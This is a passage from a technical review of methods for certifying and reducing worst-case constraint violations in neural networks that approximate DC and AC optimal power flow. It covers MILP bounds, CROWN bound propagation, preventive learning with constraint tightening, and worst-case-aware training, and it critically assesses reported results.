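The samples come close to the worst case with three loads, but mostly fall well short of it with more. The certified violations were on average 6.7 times the sampled ones, and 33 times for line limits on the 118-bus grid, so the abstract's "up to one order of magnitude" understates the gap. Distances can exceed 100% because the network may put a generator outside its permitted range. Excess cost stayed below 4% everywhere, so the danger on these grids was broken limits rather than expensive dispatch. Certificates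 can also rule out violations. No demand in the domain makes the 57-bus networks overload a line.

In 18 of 35 networks, the worst violation was at the generator on the "slack" bus. The networks predict the output of every other generator, and the slack generator makes up the difference between their total output and total demand, so the prediction errors add up there. The worst demands lay at the edge of the domain, so narrowing each load's range to between 68% and 92% cut every certified figure for the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids by more than four-fifths. This supports using a network on a smaller domain than the one it was trained on.

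On a laptop, the violation programs took about five minutes, including the time to narrow the neurons' ranges. The programs for distance and excess cost took 26 minutes on the 118-bus grid and did not finish within three hours on the 162- and 300-bus grids. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) used the same programs on networks trained with the KKT conditions in the loss.

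### Bounding the optimality gap on larger problems

The KKT conditions turn out to be unnecessary for bounding excess cost. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, study networks whose answers are always feasible, and solve

$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta,\;x}\; f(\hat x(\theta),\theta)-f(x,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x,\theta)\le 0.$$

Here x only has to be feasible. The maximisation makes it optimal, because any feasible x with a lower objective value would increase the difference. Requiring only feasibility removes many binary variables and made the 300-bus proofs up to three times faster. It also extends exact bounds to problems such as the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit), where the KKT conditions do not identify the optimum.

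The DC-OPF tests show that a gradient attack can fall well short of the true worst case. In each test, total demand could rise or fall by a set percentage, and each load could vary by a further 5%. On the 300-bus grid with total demand varying by 1%, the attack found an excess cost of $562,348 in 7 seconds, and the exact solver proved a maximum of $564,263 in just under three minutes. With total demand varying by 5%, the attack found $572,166, while the solver took almost three hours to prove a maximum of $651,164. The attack's figure was 12% too low, and a user could not have known this from its output.

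The worst inputs the exact solver finds can be equally misleading when it runs out of time. With total demand varying by 10%, the largest excess cost it found in six hours was $596,983. But this wider domain contains the narrower one, where the excess cost reaches $651,164, so the true maximum must be at least that high.

On a 1,354-bus grid, no run finished within six hours. The certified bounds ranged from $26 million to $236 million depending on the domain, while the largest excess costs found were between $0.38 million and $0.58 million. The bounds are valid but so loose that they are of little practical use to an operator. The knapsack tests had a similar problem. The proof took 11 minutes with 50 items and inputs varying by 10%, but with 80 items and inputs varying by 20%, the upper bound after six hours was still far above the value at the best input found.

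### Bound propagation

Faster methods give up exactness at first and recover it only where needed. The simplest, *interval bounds*, carries a range of possible values forward through the network. Take

$$y=\operatorname{ReLU}(\theta)+\operatorname{ReLU}(-\theta),\qquad \theta\in[-1,1].$$

The output y = ReLU(θ) + ReLU(−θ) equals |θ|, so its maximum over θ ∈ [−1, 1] is 1. Both θ and −θ range over [−1, 1], so each ReLU ranges over [0, 1] and interval bounds give y ≤ 2. This bound is loose because it is computed from each ReLU's range separately, although the two ReLUs can never both equal 1.

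CROWN, a family of bound-propagation methods, keeps this information by expressing each bound as a linear function of the input. If z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the ReLU lies between two lines:

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\operatorname{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. (The MILP gives the same line when b may be a fraction.) On [−1, 1] it is (z + 1)/2, so

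$$y\;\le\;\frac{\theta+1}{2}+\frac{-\theta+1}{2}=1.$$

The θ terms cancel, and the bound equals the true maximum.

The slope of the lower line can be chosen. If the lower lines for the two ReLUs have slopes α₁ and α₂, then y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)θ, and the right-hand side can be as low as −|α₁ − α₂|. Slopes of 1 and 0 give the poor bound y ≥ −1, while equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which matches the true minimum. The variant α-CROWN chooses the slopes by gradient descent.

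In a deeper network, the calculation runs backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU in the last layer with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight on it, then substitutes the weighted sum that feeds the neuron. It repeats these steps layer by layer until the expression depends only on θ. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Computing the ranges of the inner neurons requires additional passes.

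Sometimes no choice of slopes gives the exact maximum. The function ReLU(θ) − 2 ReLU(θ − ½) on [−1, 1] has a maximum of ½, at θ = ½, but the best bound from any choice of slopes is ¾. Splitting the domain at θ = 0 gives the exact maximum. For θ ≤ 0, both ReLUs are off and the function is zero. For θ ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals θ, and a slope of ½ for the second gives a bound of ½. β-CROWN applies branch and bound in this way, splitting neurons into on and off cases. GenBaB extends the splitting to other functions, including the squares and products in power-flow equations.

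The software α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It first runs a gradient attack, since a single bad input is enough to show that the guarantee fails. If the attack fails, it computes bounds without splitting, and it starts branching only if these are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of branches at once. The version entered in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) added a step that discards parts of a branch, which more than halved the running time on one class of control problems.

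Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, compared the tool with Gurobi on a 300-bus DC-OPF network with 1,000 ReLUs. To check all 68 generator limits together, they used the identity

$$\min(x,y)=x-\operatorname{ReLU}(x-y),$$

which turns "the smallest remaining margin" into a few extra ReLU layers on top of the network. With loads varying by 25%, the network broke the real limits. After raising the limits by 20%, α,β-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that no violation remained, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour.

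This speed applies to questions about the network's direct outputs. Verifiers of this kind could not include separate constraints, such as equations that balance power at every bus. Chevalier and colleagues proposed using multipliers to move the constraints into the objective, and tested this on a four-bus grid without branching. The network was safe in all six tests, but the bounds proved its safety in only two.

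### From yes or no to a maximum

A verifier of this type answers whether the violation stays below a given threshold ν everywhere in the domain. Giraud and colleagues turn these answers into a bound on the maximum by binary search:

1. Start with a lower end L = 0 and an upper end U that is certainly large enough.
2. Ask the verifier about the midpoint ν = (L + U)/2.
3. If it proves that no violation exceeds ν, set U = ν.
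4. If it finds an input with a larger violation, set L to that violation.
5. If it runs out of time, set L = ν and leave U unchanged.
6. Stop when U − L is small enough or the total time is up, and report U.

For the absolute-value example, the interval bounds give an initial U = 2. The search first tests whether y ≤ 1, which the linear bounds prove, so U becomes 1. It then tests whether y ≤ ½. An attack finds θ = 1, where y = 1, so L becomes 1 and the search ends because L = U.

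After a timeout, the search raises L without having found an input that reaches the new value. From then on only U is reliable, and a small difference between U and L no longer shows that U is close to the true maximum. Li and colleagues' tutorial describes a newer mode of α,β-CROWN that optimises a function directly and returns certified bounds, which makes the outer search unnecessary.

### AC power flow

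The AC power flow equations multiply voltages together, which turns the MILP into a mixed-integer program with quadratic terms. An earlier attempt to find the worst line overload of an AC-OPF neural network on a 39-bus grid did not finish in five hours. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) therefore chose a simpler problem. They bounded the largest error, relative to the true equations, of a surrogate that predicts power and current from the voltages.

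Their method replaces each product xᵢxⱼ with a new variable Xᵢⱼ. Requiring Xᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ would bring back the original difficulty, so they ask only that the matrix formed from x and X be positive semidefinite, which every true set of products satisfies. This is a convex problem, but its bounds are very loose. To tighten them, the method multiplies pairs of known inequalities. If x ≥ l and y ≥ m, then (x − l)(y − m) ≥ 0, and writing X for the product xy gives

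$$X\;\ge\;m\,x+l\,y-l\,m.$$

Even the 14-bus surrogate has 398 inequalities and so 158,404 such products. The method solves the problem with a few of them, adds those that the solution violates most, and repeats. Each round gives a valid bound at least as tight as the last. On one 14-bus example, adding 32 products over four rounds was enough to satisfy about 2,500 others.

Given equal time, Gurobi's bounds on the error in active power were on average 10 times looser on the 14-bus grid, twice as loose on the 118-bus grid and 949 times looser on the 200-bus grid. Gurobi did slightly better on reactive power at 118 buses, and it was almost a hundred times faster in one case whose quadratic terms were convex. These results compare two upper bounds, and Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis deliberately leave aside how large the bounds are, so the results don't show whether any of these surrogates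 is accurate enough to use. The networks were small, with at most 100 ReLUs, and the 200-bus bounds took around 40 minutes each.

Bound propagation has since been applied to AC-OPF on grids of up to 793 buses, but the bounds are sometimes too loose to be useful. Giraud and colleagues limited α,β-CROWN to 300 seconds per bound on the largest grids. For an ordinarily trained network that predicts voltages, the largest violation of an active-power limit in the test set was 0.75 per unit (pu), but the certified bound was 3,820 pu. They attribute such bounds to the time limit and to loose relaxations of the network. Training with the bounds in the loss reduced the 3,820 pu bound to 4.66 pu.

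*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) argues that verification is too computationally demanding and pessimistic to decide whether a network is fit for use, because worst cases are often orders of magnitude worse than average performance. This objection is strongest when the search times out, because it then gives a loose bound without the worst instance, and a network rejected on that basis may have been good enough to use. If the search finishes, it returns the worst instance, and an engineer can judge whether that demand could ever occur on the grid. Even an exact bound can be too pessimistic if the input domain lets 199 loads vary independently when real loads rise and fall together.

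The verifier cannot bound some quantities, however long it runs. If an AC-OPF network outputs only generator settings, a power-flow solver computes the line flows by iterating until it converges. Bound propagation needs a fixed sequence of operations, which this solver doesn't provide. Giraud and colleagues could therefore certify the generator settings of such a network but not the resulting line flows.

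The voltage-predicting network doesn't need the external solver, because formulas give every other quantity from the voltages. But its certificates apply to the state the network predicts. On the 793-bus grid, the loads implied by the ordinary network's voltages differed from the requested active loads by about 10% on average, so a real grid serving the requested loads would be in a somewhat different state from the certified one.

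## Retraining on worst-case inputs with tightened constraints

A certified bound shows how badly a trained network can fail but doesn't make the network any better. One way to improve the network is *constraint tightening*, training it against stricter limits than the real ones. If a power line can carry 100 megawatts and every training example puts at most 93 on it, a prediction that exceeds the stricter limit by 5 megawatts is still safe. The margin must be larger than the network's worst error but small enough that every instance still has a solution.

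*Learning Optimal Solutions for Extremely Fast AC Optimal Power Flow* (Zamzam and Baker, 2019) used an early form of this idea, training on solutions strictly inside the limits. *Decision-Focused Surrogate Modeling for Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (2024) observes that most methods of this kind make feasible answers more likely without guaranteeing them.

In *DeepOPF+*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2020) worked out how large the margin must be in DC-OPF. If each generator's predicted output is off by at most ε, the errors add up at the slack generator, so with n generators its output is off by at most (n − 1)ε. The flow on a line is off by at most kε, where k is the sum of the line's sensitivities to every bus. On a 118-bus grid with 19 generators, errors of 1 megawatt can add up to 18 megawatts at the slack generator, and the bound for the most sensitive line is 52 megawatts. The line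 bound is pessimistic because k also counts buses without generators. The researchers had no tight bound on ε for their networks, so they tried margins between 0.5% and 7%. On a 200-bus grid, 63% of the test answers were feasible with no margin, 95% with a margin of 5% and all of them with 7%, at an average cost 1.94% above the optimum.

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues replaced this trial and error with a framework called *preventive learning*. It computes the largest usable margin, finds a network size that can stay within it, and retrains a network of that size on its own worst-case inputs.

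### The largest usable margin

Write each constraint as g_j(x, θ) ≤ e_j, where e_j is a constant. (If e_j is zero, add the same positive number to both sides.) Tightening at rate η replaces it with

$$g_j(x,\theta)\;\le\;e_j-\eta\,|e_j|.$$

The largest rate that leaves every instance solvable is

$$\Delta=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\max_{x}\;\min_j\;\frac{e_j-g_j(x,\theta)}{|e_j|},$$

where x ranges over the feasible decisions for θ. For each instance, the inner part finds the decision whose tightest limit has the most room to spare. The outer minimum then picks the instance with the least room.

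With linear constraints, the KKT conditions can replace the inner problem, making the whole calculation a MILP. In DC-OPF, the network's last layer keeps every generator output it predicts within its range, so only the line limits and the slack generator's limits need a margin. Zhao and colleagues also leave out the 65% to 81% of line limits that no combination of demand and generation could reach. The largest tightening rates were 7.0% on a 30-bus grid, 16.7% on a 118-bus grid and 21.6% on a 300-bus grid.

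The earlier one-variable problem can illustrate the whole framework if x also has an upper limit. The problem is then to minimise x subject to θ² ≤ x ≤ 1.2, with θ between 0 and 1. x has the least room at θ = 1, where it must lie between 1 and 1.2. Choosing x = 1.1 leaves 0.1 on either side, so the largest margin is 0.1, measured here in units of x rather than as a percentage. The tightened problem is to minimise x subject to θ² + 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1.1.

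### A network that stays within the margin

The next step asks whether a network of a given size can keep its worst violation of the tightened limits below Δ:

$$\rho=\min_{w}\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\max_j\;\frac{g_j(\hat x,\theta)-\big(e_j-\Delta|e_j|\big)}{|e_j|}.$$

If ρ ≤ Δ, then for every instance and every constraint,

$$g_j(\hat x,\theta)\;\le\;e_j-\Delta|e_j|+\rho\,|e_j|\;\le\;e_j,$$

so the network satisfies all the original limits. It may break the tightened ones, but never by more than the margin.

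To look for such a network, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly use a MILP to find the current network's worst input, then adjust the weights by one gradient step to reduce the violation there. Danskin's theorem justifies this step, because the gradient of the maximum violation with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the violation at the input that attains the maximum. If the worst violation stays above Δ, the procedure doubles the number of neurons in each layer and starts again.

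The width doubling should eventually end because a wide enough network can approximate a continuous solution map as closely as required. But gradient descent may not find suitable weights, even though they exist. The experiments don't test the doubling rule, since the first width tried was large enough on all three grids. The largest network had layers of 256, 128 and 64 neurons.

This step produces a network whose outputs are feasible for every input but can have a high cost, because nothing in the calculation favours low-cost outputs. In the small example, a network that outputs 1.1 for every θ satisfies even the tightened limits. Its average cost is 1.1, while the average optimal cost is 0.33.

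### The Adversarial Sample-Aware algorithm

The third step trains a network of the same size for low cost as well as feasibility. It uses a margin η, which can be any rate up to Δ. Let x^η(θ) be the optimal solution of the tightened problem, N the number of decision variables and m the number of tightened constraints. With the weights used in the grid tests, the loss is

$$\ell(w,\theta)=\frac1N\big\|\hat x-x^{\eta}(\theta)\big\|^2+\frac1m\sum_j\max\big\{g_j(\hat x,\theta)-e_j+\eta|e_j|,\;0\big\}.$$

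The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Solve the tightened problem for a random sample of instances and train the network on them.
2. Use the MILP to find the instance where the network breaks the tightened limits by most. Call this relative violation γ.
3. If γ ≤ η, stop. The original limits hold everywhere, by the same inequality as in the previous step.
4. Otherwise, draw 100 instances near the worst one, with each load within 1% of its value there. Solve the tightened problem for all of them and for the worst instance itself, and add the results to the training set.
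5. Train again until the network satisfies the original limits at all the new points, or for at most 200 passes through the data. Then return to step 2.

In the small example, fitting a straight line to θ² + 0.1 by least squares gives θ − 0.067. Its worst inputs are 0 and 1, where it breaks the tightened limit by 0.167 and the real one by 0.067. Adding copies of these two inputs raises the line. When they make up 40% of the training set, the fitted line is x̂ = θ. This breaks the tightened limit by exactly 0.1, so the algorithm stops. The line satisfies θ² ≤ x̂ ≤ 1.2 for every θ, and its average objective value is 0.5, less than half that of the constant answer.

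A larger network can use a smaller margin. With a single ReLU, the prediction can be two straight pieces that meet at θ = ½. The least-squares fit then falls short of the curve by at most 0.042, so a margin of that size makes it feasible everywhere without retraining, with an average objective value of 0.375. On the grids, Zhao and colleagues likewise use wider networks with a 3% margin than with a 7% margin.

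### Results on DC-OPF

In the tests, each load varied independently between 100% and 130% of its default value. The training set had 50,000 instances and the test set 10,000. With tightening alone, the share of feasible answers on the test set for the 118-bus grid rose from 54% with no margin to 81% with a margin of 1%, 98.6% with 3% and 100% with 7%. The other two grids also reached 100% at 7%.

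The MILP found large violations in these same networks. The table compares these networks with those from the second and third steps. Each cell gives the figures for the 30-, 118- and 300-bus grids.

| Training | Worst violation (% of the limit) | Average excess cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7% margin, ordinary training | 0.71 / 43.96 / 252.88 | 0.04 / 0.50 / 0.14 |
| Minimising the worst violation only | none | 0.08 / 2.42 / 0.98 |
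| 7% margin, retraining on worst inputs | none | 0.03 / 0.43 / 0.07 |

A network with no violations in 10,000 test cases could therefore still exceed a limit by two and a half times its value. The worst inputs again lay on the boundary of the domain. With the margin already in place, retraining removed the violations and slightly lowered the average cost on these grids, although the margin itself raises costs.

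Zhao and colleagues also trained separate networks for light load (100–115% of default) and heavy load (115–130%), and compared them with four other methods. Two of these train the network with penalties and then repair infeasible answers, one by projection and the other by gradient steps that reduce the violation. The third uses the network's output as the starting point for a conventional solver. The fourth, a gauge map, finds a point inside the feasible region and uses it to turn the network's output into a feasible answer. The table gives the heavy-load results for 118 and 300 buses. The first two columns describe answers before any repair, while the cost and speed columns include repair.

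| Method | Feasible (%) | Worst violation (%) | Excess cost (%) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, then projection | 54.9 / 78.4 | 44.8 / 443.0 | 0.21 / 0.08 | 125 / 98 |
| Penalty, then gradient correction | 55.4 / 82.9 | 43.1 / 348.1 | 0.24 / 0.07 | 124 / 102 |
| Starting point for a solver | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2.3 / 1.1 |
| Gauge map | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0.39 / 0.06 | 16 / 2.7 |
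| Preventive learning, 3% margin | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0.19 / 0.03 | 226 / 136 |
| Preventive learning, 7% margin | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0.41 / 0.06 | 228 / 138 |

The abstract's speed-up of 228 times and excess cost below 0.19% come from different networks. The network that was 228 times faster had an excess cost of 0.41%. The 3% network was 226 times faster and had an excess cost of 0.19%, which makes it the better choice here because the difference in speed is negligible. Speed-ups were higher on the 118-bus grid partly because the conventional solver, Pypower, was slower there, needing about 25 iterations per instance compared with 11 on the 300-bus grid.

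The speed-up column overstates the time saved by the two methods that repair their answers. Zhao and colleagues compute the ratio of running times for each test case and then average the ratios, so a few slow repairs hardly affect the result. On the 300-bus grid, the method with gradient correction took 58 milliseconds per case on average and Pypower took 84, so the correction method saved less than a third of the total time despite its listed speed-up of 102. The preventive networks took 0.6 milliseconds and needed no repair.

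### What the training costs

Setting up a network took about an hour for the 30-bus grid, 10 to 13 hours for the 118-bus grid and 189 to 231 hours for the 300-bus grid. Finding the margin took at most 20 minutes. Retraining took up to 52 hours. It needed at most 52 rounds with a 7% margin and 152 with a 3% margin.

On the 300-bus grid, checking that the network was wide enough took 178 hours, most of the total time. The guarantee for the final network doesn't depend on this check, because the test that stops the retraining proves feasibility by itself. A user could therefore skip the width check and go straight to retraining, at the risk of spending hours on a network that is too narrow to succeed.

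Labelling the new points took little time by comparison. Even 152 rounds of 101 instances are only about 15,000 DC-OPF problems, which Pypower can solve in roughly half an hour. If each instance took minutes to solve, the same number of labels would take weeks on one machine.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the set-up time matters little because an operator uses the network so often. They estimate that, on the 118-bus grid, it adds under 0.5 milliseconds per solution if the operator solves 1,000 cases every five minutes for a year. On the 300-bus grid, the same calculation gives 6 to 8 milliseconds, about ten times as long as the network takes to produce a solution. That is still far less than Pypower's time, but it cuts the effective speed-up to roughly tenfold. The calculation also holds only if the grid stays the same for the year, since a change to its lines alters the constraints and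 requires a new neural network.

### How far the guarantee extends

With linear constraints, a solver that runs out of time still gives bounds that are safe to use. In the margin calculation, using its lower bound on Δ tightens the constraints less than possible but keeps every instance solvable. In the search for the worst input, its upper bound on the violation still holds, so no unsafe network can pass the test, though a safe one may fail.

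With curved constraints, even convex ones, the same programs become non-convex, and a solver may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. The computed margin can then be too large, which leaves some instances without a solution, and the computed violation can be too small, which lets an unsafe network pass. In practice, the guarantee holds only for linear constraints, although the 2021 title refers to feasibility for "convex constraints". The conference version, by Zhao, Pan and colleagues, is more accurately titled *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Linear Constraints*.

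A non-convex objective causes no such difficulty, because none of the feasibility checks involve the objective. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this on

$$\min_y\;\tfrac12\,y^\top Qy+p^\top\sin(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ay=\theta,\quad -h\le Gy\le h,$$

with 50 variables, 25 equations and 25 pairs of limits. A network trained only to minimise the worst violation had an excess cost of 71%. Retraining with a 5% margin reduced this to 0.34%, with no violations and a speed-up of 145 times. The two penalty methods were feasible on only 39.8% of test cases before repair, and the gauge map's excess cost was over 1,000%. But this problem is unusually easy to make feasible. Its largest margin is 100%, meaning that every instance would still have a solution if all the limits in h shrank to zero. The 30-bus grid, with a largest margin of 7%, is a harder test of the method.

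If Δ is zero, any tightening of the constraints would make some instance unsolvable. This happens when an instance forces a limit to hold exactly, such as a demand that can be met only with a line at full capacity. Without tightening, the network would have to be exactly right on that instance. In the small example, lowering the upper limit from 1.2 to 1 makes Δ zero, because x must then equal 1 when θ = 1. Zhao and colleagues suggest excluding such extreme inputs from the domain.

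An equation between decision variables leaves no room for error on any instance, so the framework first eliminates linear equations. The network predicts some of the variables, and the equations determine the rest, as with the slack generator in DC-OPF. The AC power-flow equations are nonlinear, and Zhao and colleagues leave that case to future work. They also caution that a solution that satisfies every DC limit may be infeasible on the real grid, partly because DC-OPF ignores line losses.

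Zhao and colleagues prove that the retraining finishes, but only by assuming that after each round the network is feasible in a small neighbourhood of every worst input found so far, so that the neighbourhoods eventually cover the whole domain. Training may not achieve this, since fitting new points can bring back old errors. Even if it does, the number of rounds in the argument is enormous, because each neighbourhood extends only 1% either side of a worst input. Covering a range of 100–130% takes about 14 neighbourhoods for one load and more than 10¹⁰⁰ for the 99 loads of the 118-bus grid. The actual runs ended within 152 rounds, so the theorem doesn't explain why the method works. The feasibility guarantee rests on the final MILP check, which doesn't depend on any assumption about training. If the retrained network never passes that check, the user can still fall back on the more expensive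 network from the second step.

### Later work

*Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) applies retraining on worst-case inputs to AC-OPF, on grids of 39 to 162 buses. Its MILP covers only the generator limits, whose violations can be computed directly from the neural network's output, without the nonlinear power-flow equations. A second program finds the input farthest from the worst one at which the violation is still at least a set fraction of the worst violation. The method draws new training points from a box defined by this distance. The box can also contain inputs on which the neural network performs well, because the program finds only the farthest input that meets the threshold.

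For the new points, a second network predicts the voltages, and the loss penalises any broken limits and any mismatch between the predictions and the power-flow equations. This avoids solving AC-OPF to label the new points, but without labels they carry no information about which dispatch is cheapest.

Training ran for 600 iterations, with 1,000 new targeted points added after every 200. A comparison network received 2,000 extra random points at the start to keep the training sets similar in size. The worst generator violation fell steeply on all four grids with the targeted points. With random points, it fell slightly on two grids and rose on the other two, so the improvement came from the location of the points rather than their number. The method has no margin and stops after a fixed number of iterations, so it reduces the worst violation but does not ensure that the final network is feasible.

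Two members of the DeepOPF+ group have since worked on repairing answers after the network produces them. Liang, Chen and Low (2024), in *Homeomorphic Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility for Constrained Optimization*, object that existing methods either require too much computation or lack a guarantee. Their method covers all closed and bounded convex sets, including the curved ones for which preventive learning has no guarantee. Giraud and colleagues still address violations during training, but they replace the separate search for worst-case inputs with a loss term that penalises a bound on the worst violation.

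## Training directly on certified bounds

Retraining on worst-case inputs changes the training data. A more direct approach is to include the size of the worst violation in the loss, so that each weight update is aimed at reducing it.

The one-variable example shows why this differs from an ordinary penalty. The constraint is x ≥ θ² for θ between 0 and 1, and the predictor is a straight line. Take the mean squared error as the loss and add λ times the shortfall, either averaged over the instances or at its worst. By symmetry, the best line has slope 1 in both cases, so the prediction is θ + a and training only has to choose a. While violations remain, the best a satisfies

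$$2a+\tfrac13=\lambda\cdot(\text{share of infeasible answers})\qquad\text{or}\qquad 2a+\tfrac13=\lambda,$$

with the average penalty on the left and the worst-case penalty on the right. The average penalty weakens as violations become rarer, so no finite λ removes them all. With λ = 1, 17% of the answers are still infeasible and the worst shortfall is 0.080. The worst-case penalty keeps its full strength until the last violation is gone. With λ = 1/3 it gives a = 0, and the line x̂ = θ is feasible everywhere.

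The worst shortfall for this line can be read off at the endpoints, but computing it for a neural network is a hard problem, and training requires solving it hundreds of times. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers working on OPF moved from penalties at sampled points to the exact worst case, and then to a bound on it that is much faster to compute.

### Optimality conditions at sampled points

In their 2021 work on DC-OPF, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis used a *physics-informed* neural network, whose loss includes the equations of the problem as well as the prediction error. For DC-OPF, these equations are the KKT conditions. One part of the network predicts the generator outputs p, and a separate set of layers predicts the multipliers μ. The loss on one instance is

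$$\ell=\Lambda_P\,|\hat p-p^*|+\Lambda_L\,|\hat\mu-\mu^*|+\Lambda_\varepsilon\,(\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}+\varepsilon_{\text{comp}}+\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}+\varepsilon_{\text{prim}}).$$

The four ε terms measure how far the prediction is from satisfying the KKT conditions, and all four are zero at an optimal solution. The last one, ε_prim, is the total constraint violation.

Only the first two terms of the loss need a solved instance, so the network can also train on *collocation points*, which are random demands whose optimal dispatch nobody has computed. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis sampled 100,000 demands, solved a fifth of them for training and testing, and used half as collocation points. This let them penalise violations at far more points than they had solved.

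After training, they computed certified worst cases with the mixed-integer programs of Venzke and colleagues. Each cell gives the generator violation, then the line violation, in megawatts.

| Grid | Plain network | Generator-limit penalty, absolute | Generator-limit penalty, exponential | All KKT conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 365 / 146 | 265 / 63 | 144 / 87 | 133 / 54 |
| 118 buses | 572 / 252 | 246 / 131 | 177 / 114 | 209 / 95 |
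| 162 buses | 1,725 / 1,224 | 861 / 1,193 | 672 / 657 | 696 / 475 |

The full set of optimality conditions cut generator and line violations by 60% to 64% on every grid. A simple penalty that grew exponentially with violations of generator limits reduced those violations about as much. Such a penalty concentrates on the largest violations, so it is closer to a worst-case objective. The optimality conditions made more difference to line violations, which the simple penalty ignores.

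The comparison somewhat favours the new networks. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried several values of the weights Λ and kept those with the lowest certified generator violation. The plain network had no such weights to tune, so part of the improvement may come from choosing the best of several attempts. The new networks also took almost three times as long to train.

Fewer violations did not always come with lower costs. On the 162-bus grid, the certified worst excess cost rose from 58% to 69% when the loss included all the conditions, although according to the discussion of the results it improved on all three grids.

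### An exact worst case inside the loss

Choosing weights by their certified violation uses the certificate only after each training run. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, brought it inside the run. Earlier methods had given extra weight to the worst points in the training set, but these depend on the set containing the dangerous cases. The new loss takes the maximum over the whole domain:

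$$\min_w\;\Lambda_0\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\,|\hat x(\theta)-x^*(\theta)|+\Lambda_{\text{wc}}\,\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\,v_g(\hat x(\theta)),$$

where v_g is the largest violation of any generator limit. Training works as follows:

1. Train on the prediction error alone for a set number of iterations.
2. Solve a MILP to find the worst demand, and record which ReLUs are on and which are off there.
3. Fix every ReLU in that state. The network is now linear in the demand, so the MILP becomes a linear program.
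4. Put the linear program into an optimisation layer, which gives the gradient of its maximum with respect to the weights.
5. Add this to the gradient of the prediction error, update the weights, and return to step 2.

Step 3 assumes that a small change in the weights leaves the on-off pattern at the worst demand unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also take gradient steps on the worst violation when they check whether a network is wide enough, but they ignore accuracy at that stage. In the method described here, each update also reduces the prediction error.

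To save computation, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis applied the worst-case term only to the weights and biases of the output layer. In most cases, the worst violation was 8 to 10 times as sensitive to these parameters as to the weights of other layers. They also left out line and voltage limits and used small networks with three layers of 15 neurons. The table gives the certified worst generator violation for a plain network, one trained with an ordinary penalty for breaking generator limits, and one trained on the worst case. The DC figures are in megawatts. The AC figures also cover reactive power, the part of AC power that flows back and forth without doing useful work.

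| Grid | DC-OPF: plain / penalty / worst case | AC-OPF: plain / penalty / worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 741 / 459 / 419 | 42 / 42 / 0 |
| 57 buses | 1,708 / 1,230 / 361 | 13 / 13 / 6 |
| 118 buses | 2,374 / 2,334 / 1,801 | 8,679 / 9,069 / 4,659 |
| 162 buses | 12,202 / 11,418 / 6,985 | 13,342 / 13,141 / 10,305 |

On the 39-bus AC grid, the worst violation fell to zero, so no demand in the domain can make that neural network break a generator limit. The ordinary penalty had almost no effect on the two larger grids and made the neural network for the 118-bus AC grid slightly worse. Training on the worst case helped on every grid, and the average prediction error on test data stayed the same or fell slightly.

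The paper's summary slightly overstates the improvements. It reports reductions of 30% to 80% for DC-OPF and over 25% for AC-OPF, but the tables show 24% on the 118-bus DC grid and 23% on the 162-bus AC grid. The remaining violations are also very large. Training reduced the 118-bus AC network's violation by almost half, but the network was still unsafe because it could exceed a generator limit by 4,659 units on a grid whose maximum load is 4,242 megawatts.

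Training took one to two hours, compared with three to five minutes for a plain network. A faster version starts from a network that has finished ordinary training and reduces its worst violation. To preserve accuracy, it uses *elastic weight consolidation*, a penalty on changing the weights that matter most for what the network has learned. On the 118- and 162-bus AC grids, 25 iterations cut the worst violation by 20% to 30% and added only 10 to 15 minutes. More iterations helped little on the smaller grid, where the average error began to rise. On the larger grid the worst violation rose again, so a user has to stop the training at the right time.

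### Replacing the exact worst case with a bound

Solving a MILP at every update is practical only for small networks. Giraud and colleagues replaced the MILP with CROWN, which bounds a network's outputs using linear functions of the input. The bound is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it during training.

Write ν̄ₙ for CROWN's upper bound on the violation of limit n over the whole domain. The loss is

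$$\ell_{\text{total}}=\ell_{\text{ordinary}}+\Lambda_{\text{wc}}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{n\in c}\bar\nu_n(w),$$

where c runs over the types of limit and N_c is the number of limits of each type. During training, Giraud and colleagues use the basic version of CROWN, which sets the slopes of its bounding lines by a fixed rule. Optimising the slopes would give tighter bounds but would require an inner loop at every step. They use the slower α,β-CROWN only for the final certificates.

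They tried this loss on two designs for AC-OPF:

- The *power network* predicts the active power and voltage of each generator and leaves the rest to a power-flow solver, so the bounds cover only the generator settings.
- The *voltage network* predicts the real and imaginary parts of the voltage at every bus. Since fixed formulas give everything else, the bounds can cover voltages, line flows, and both active and reactive generation.

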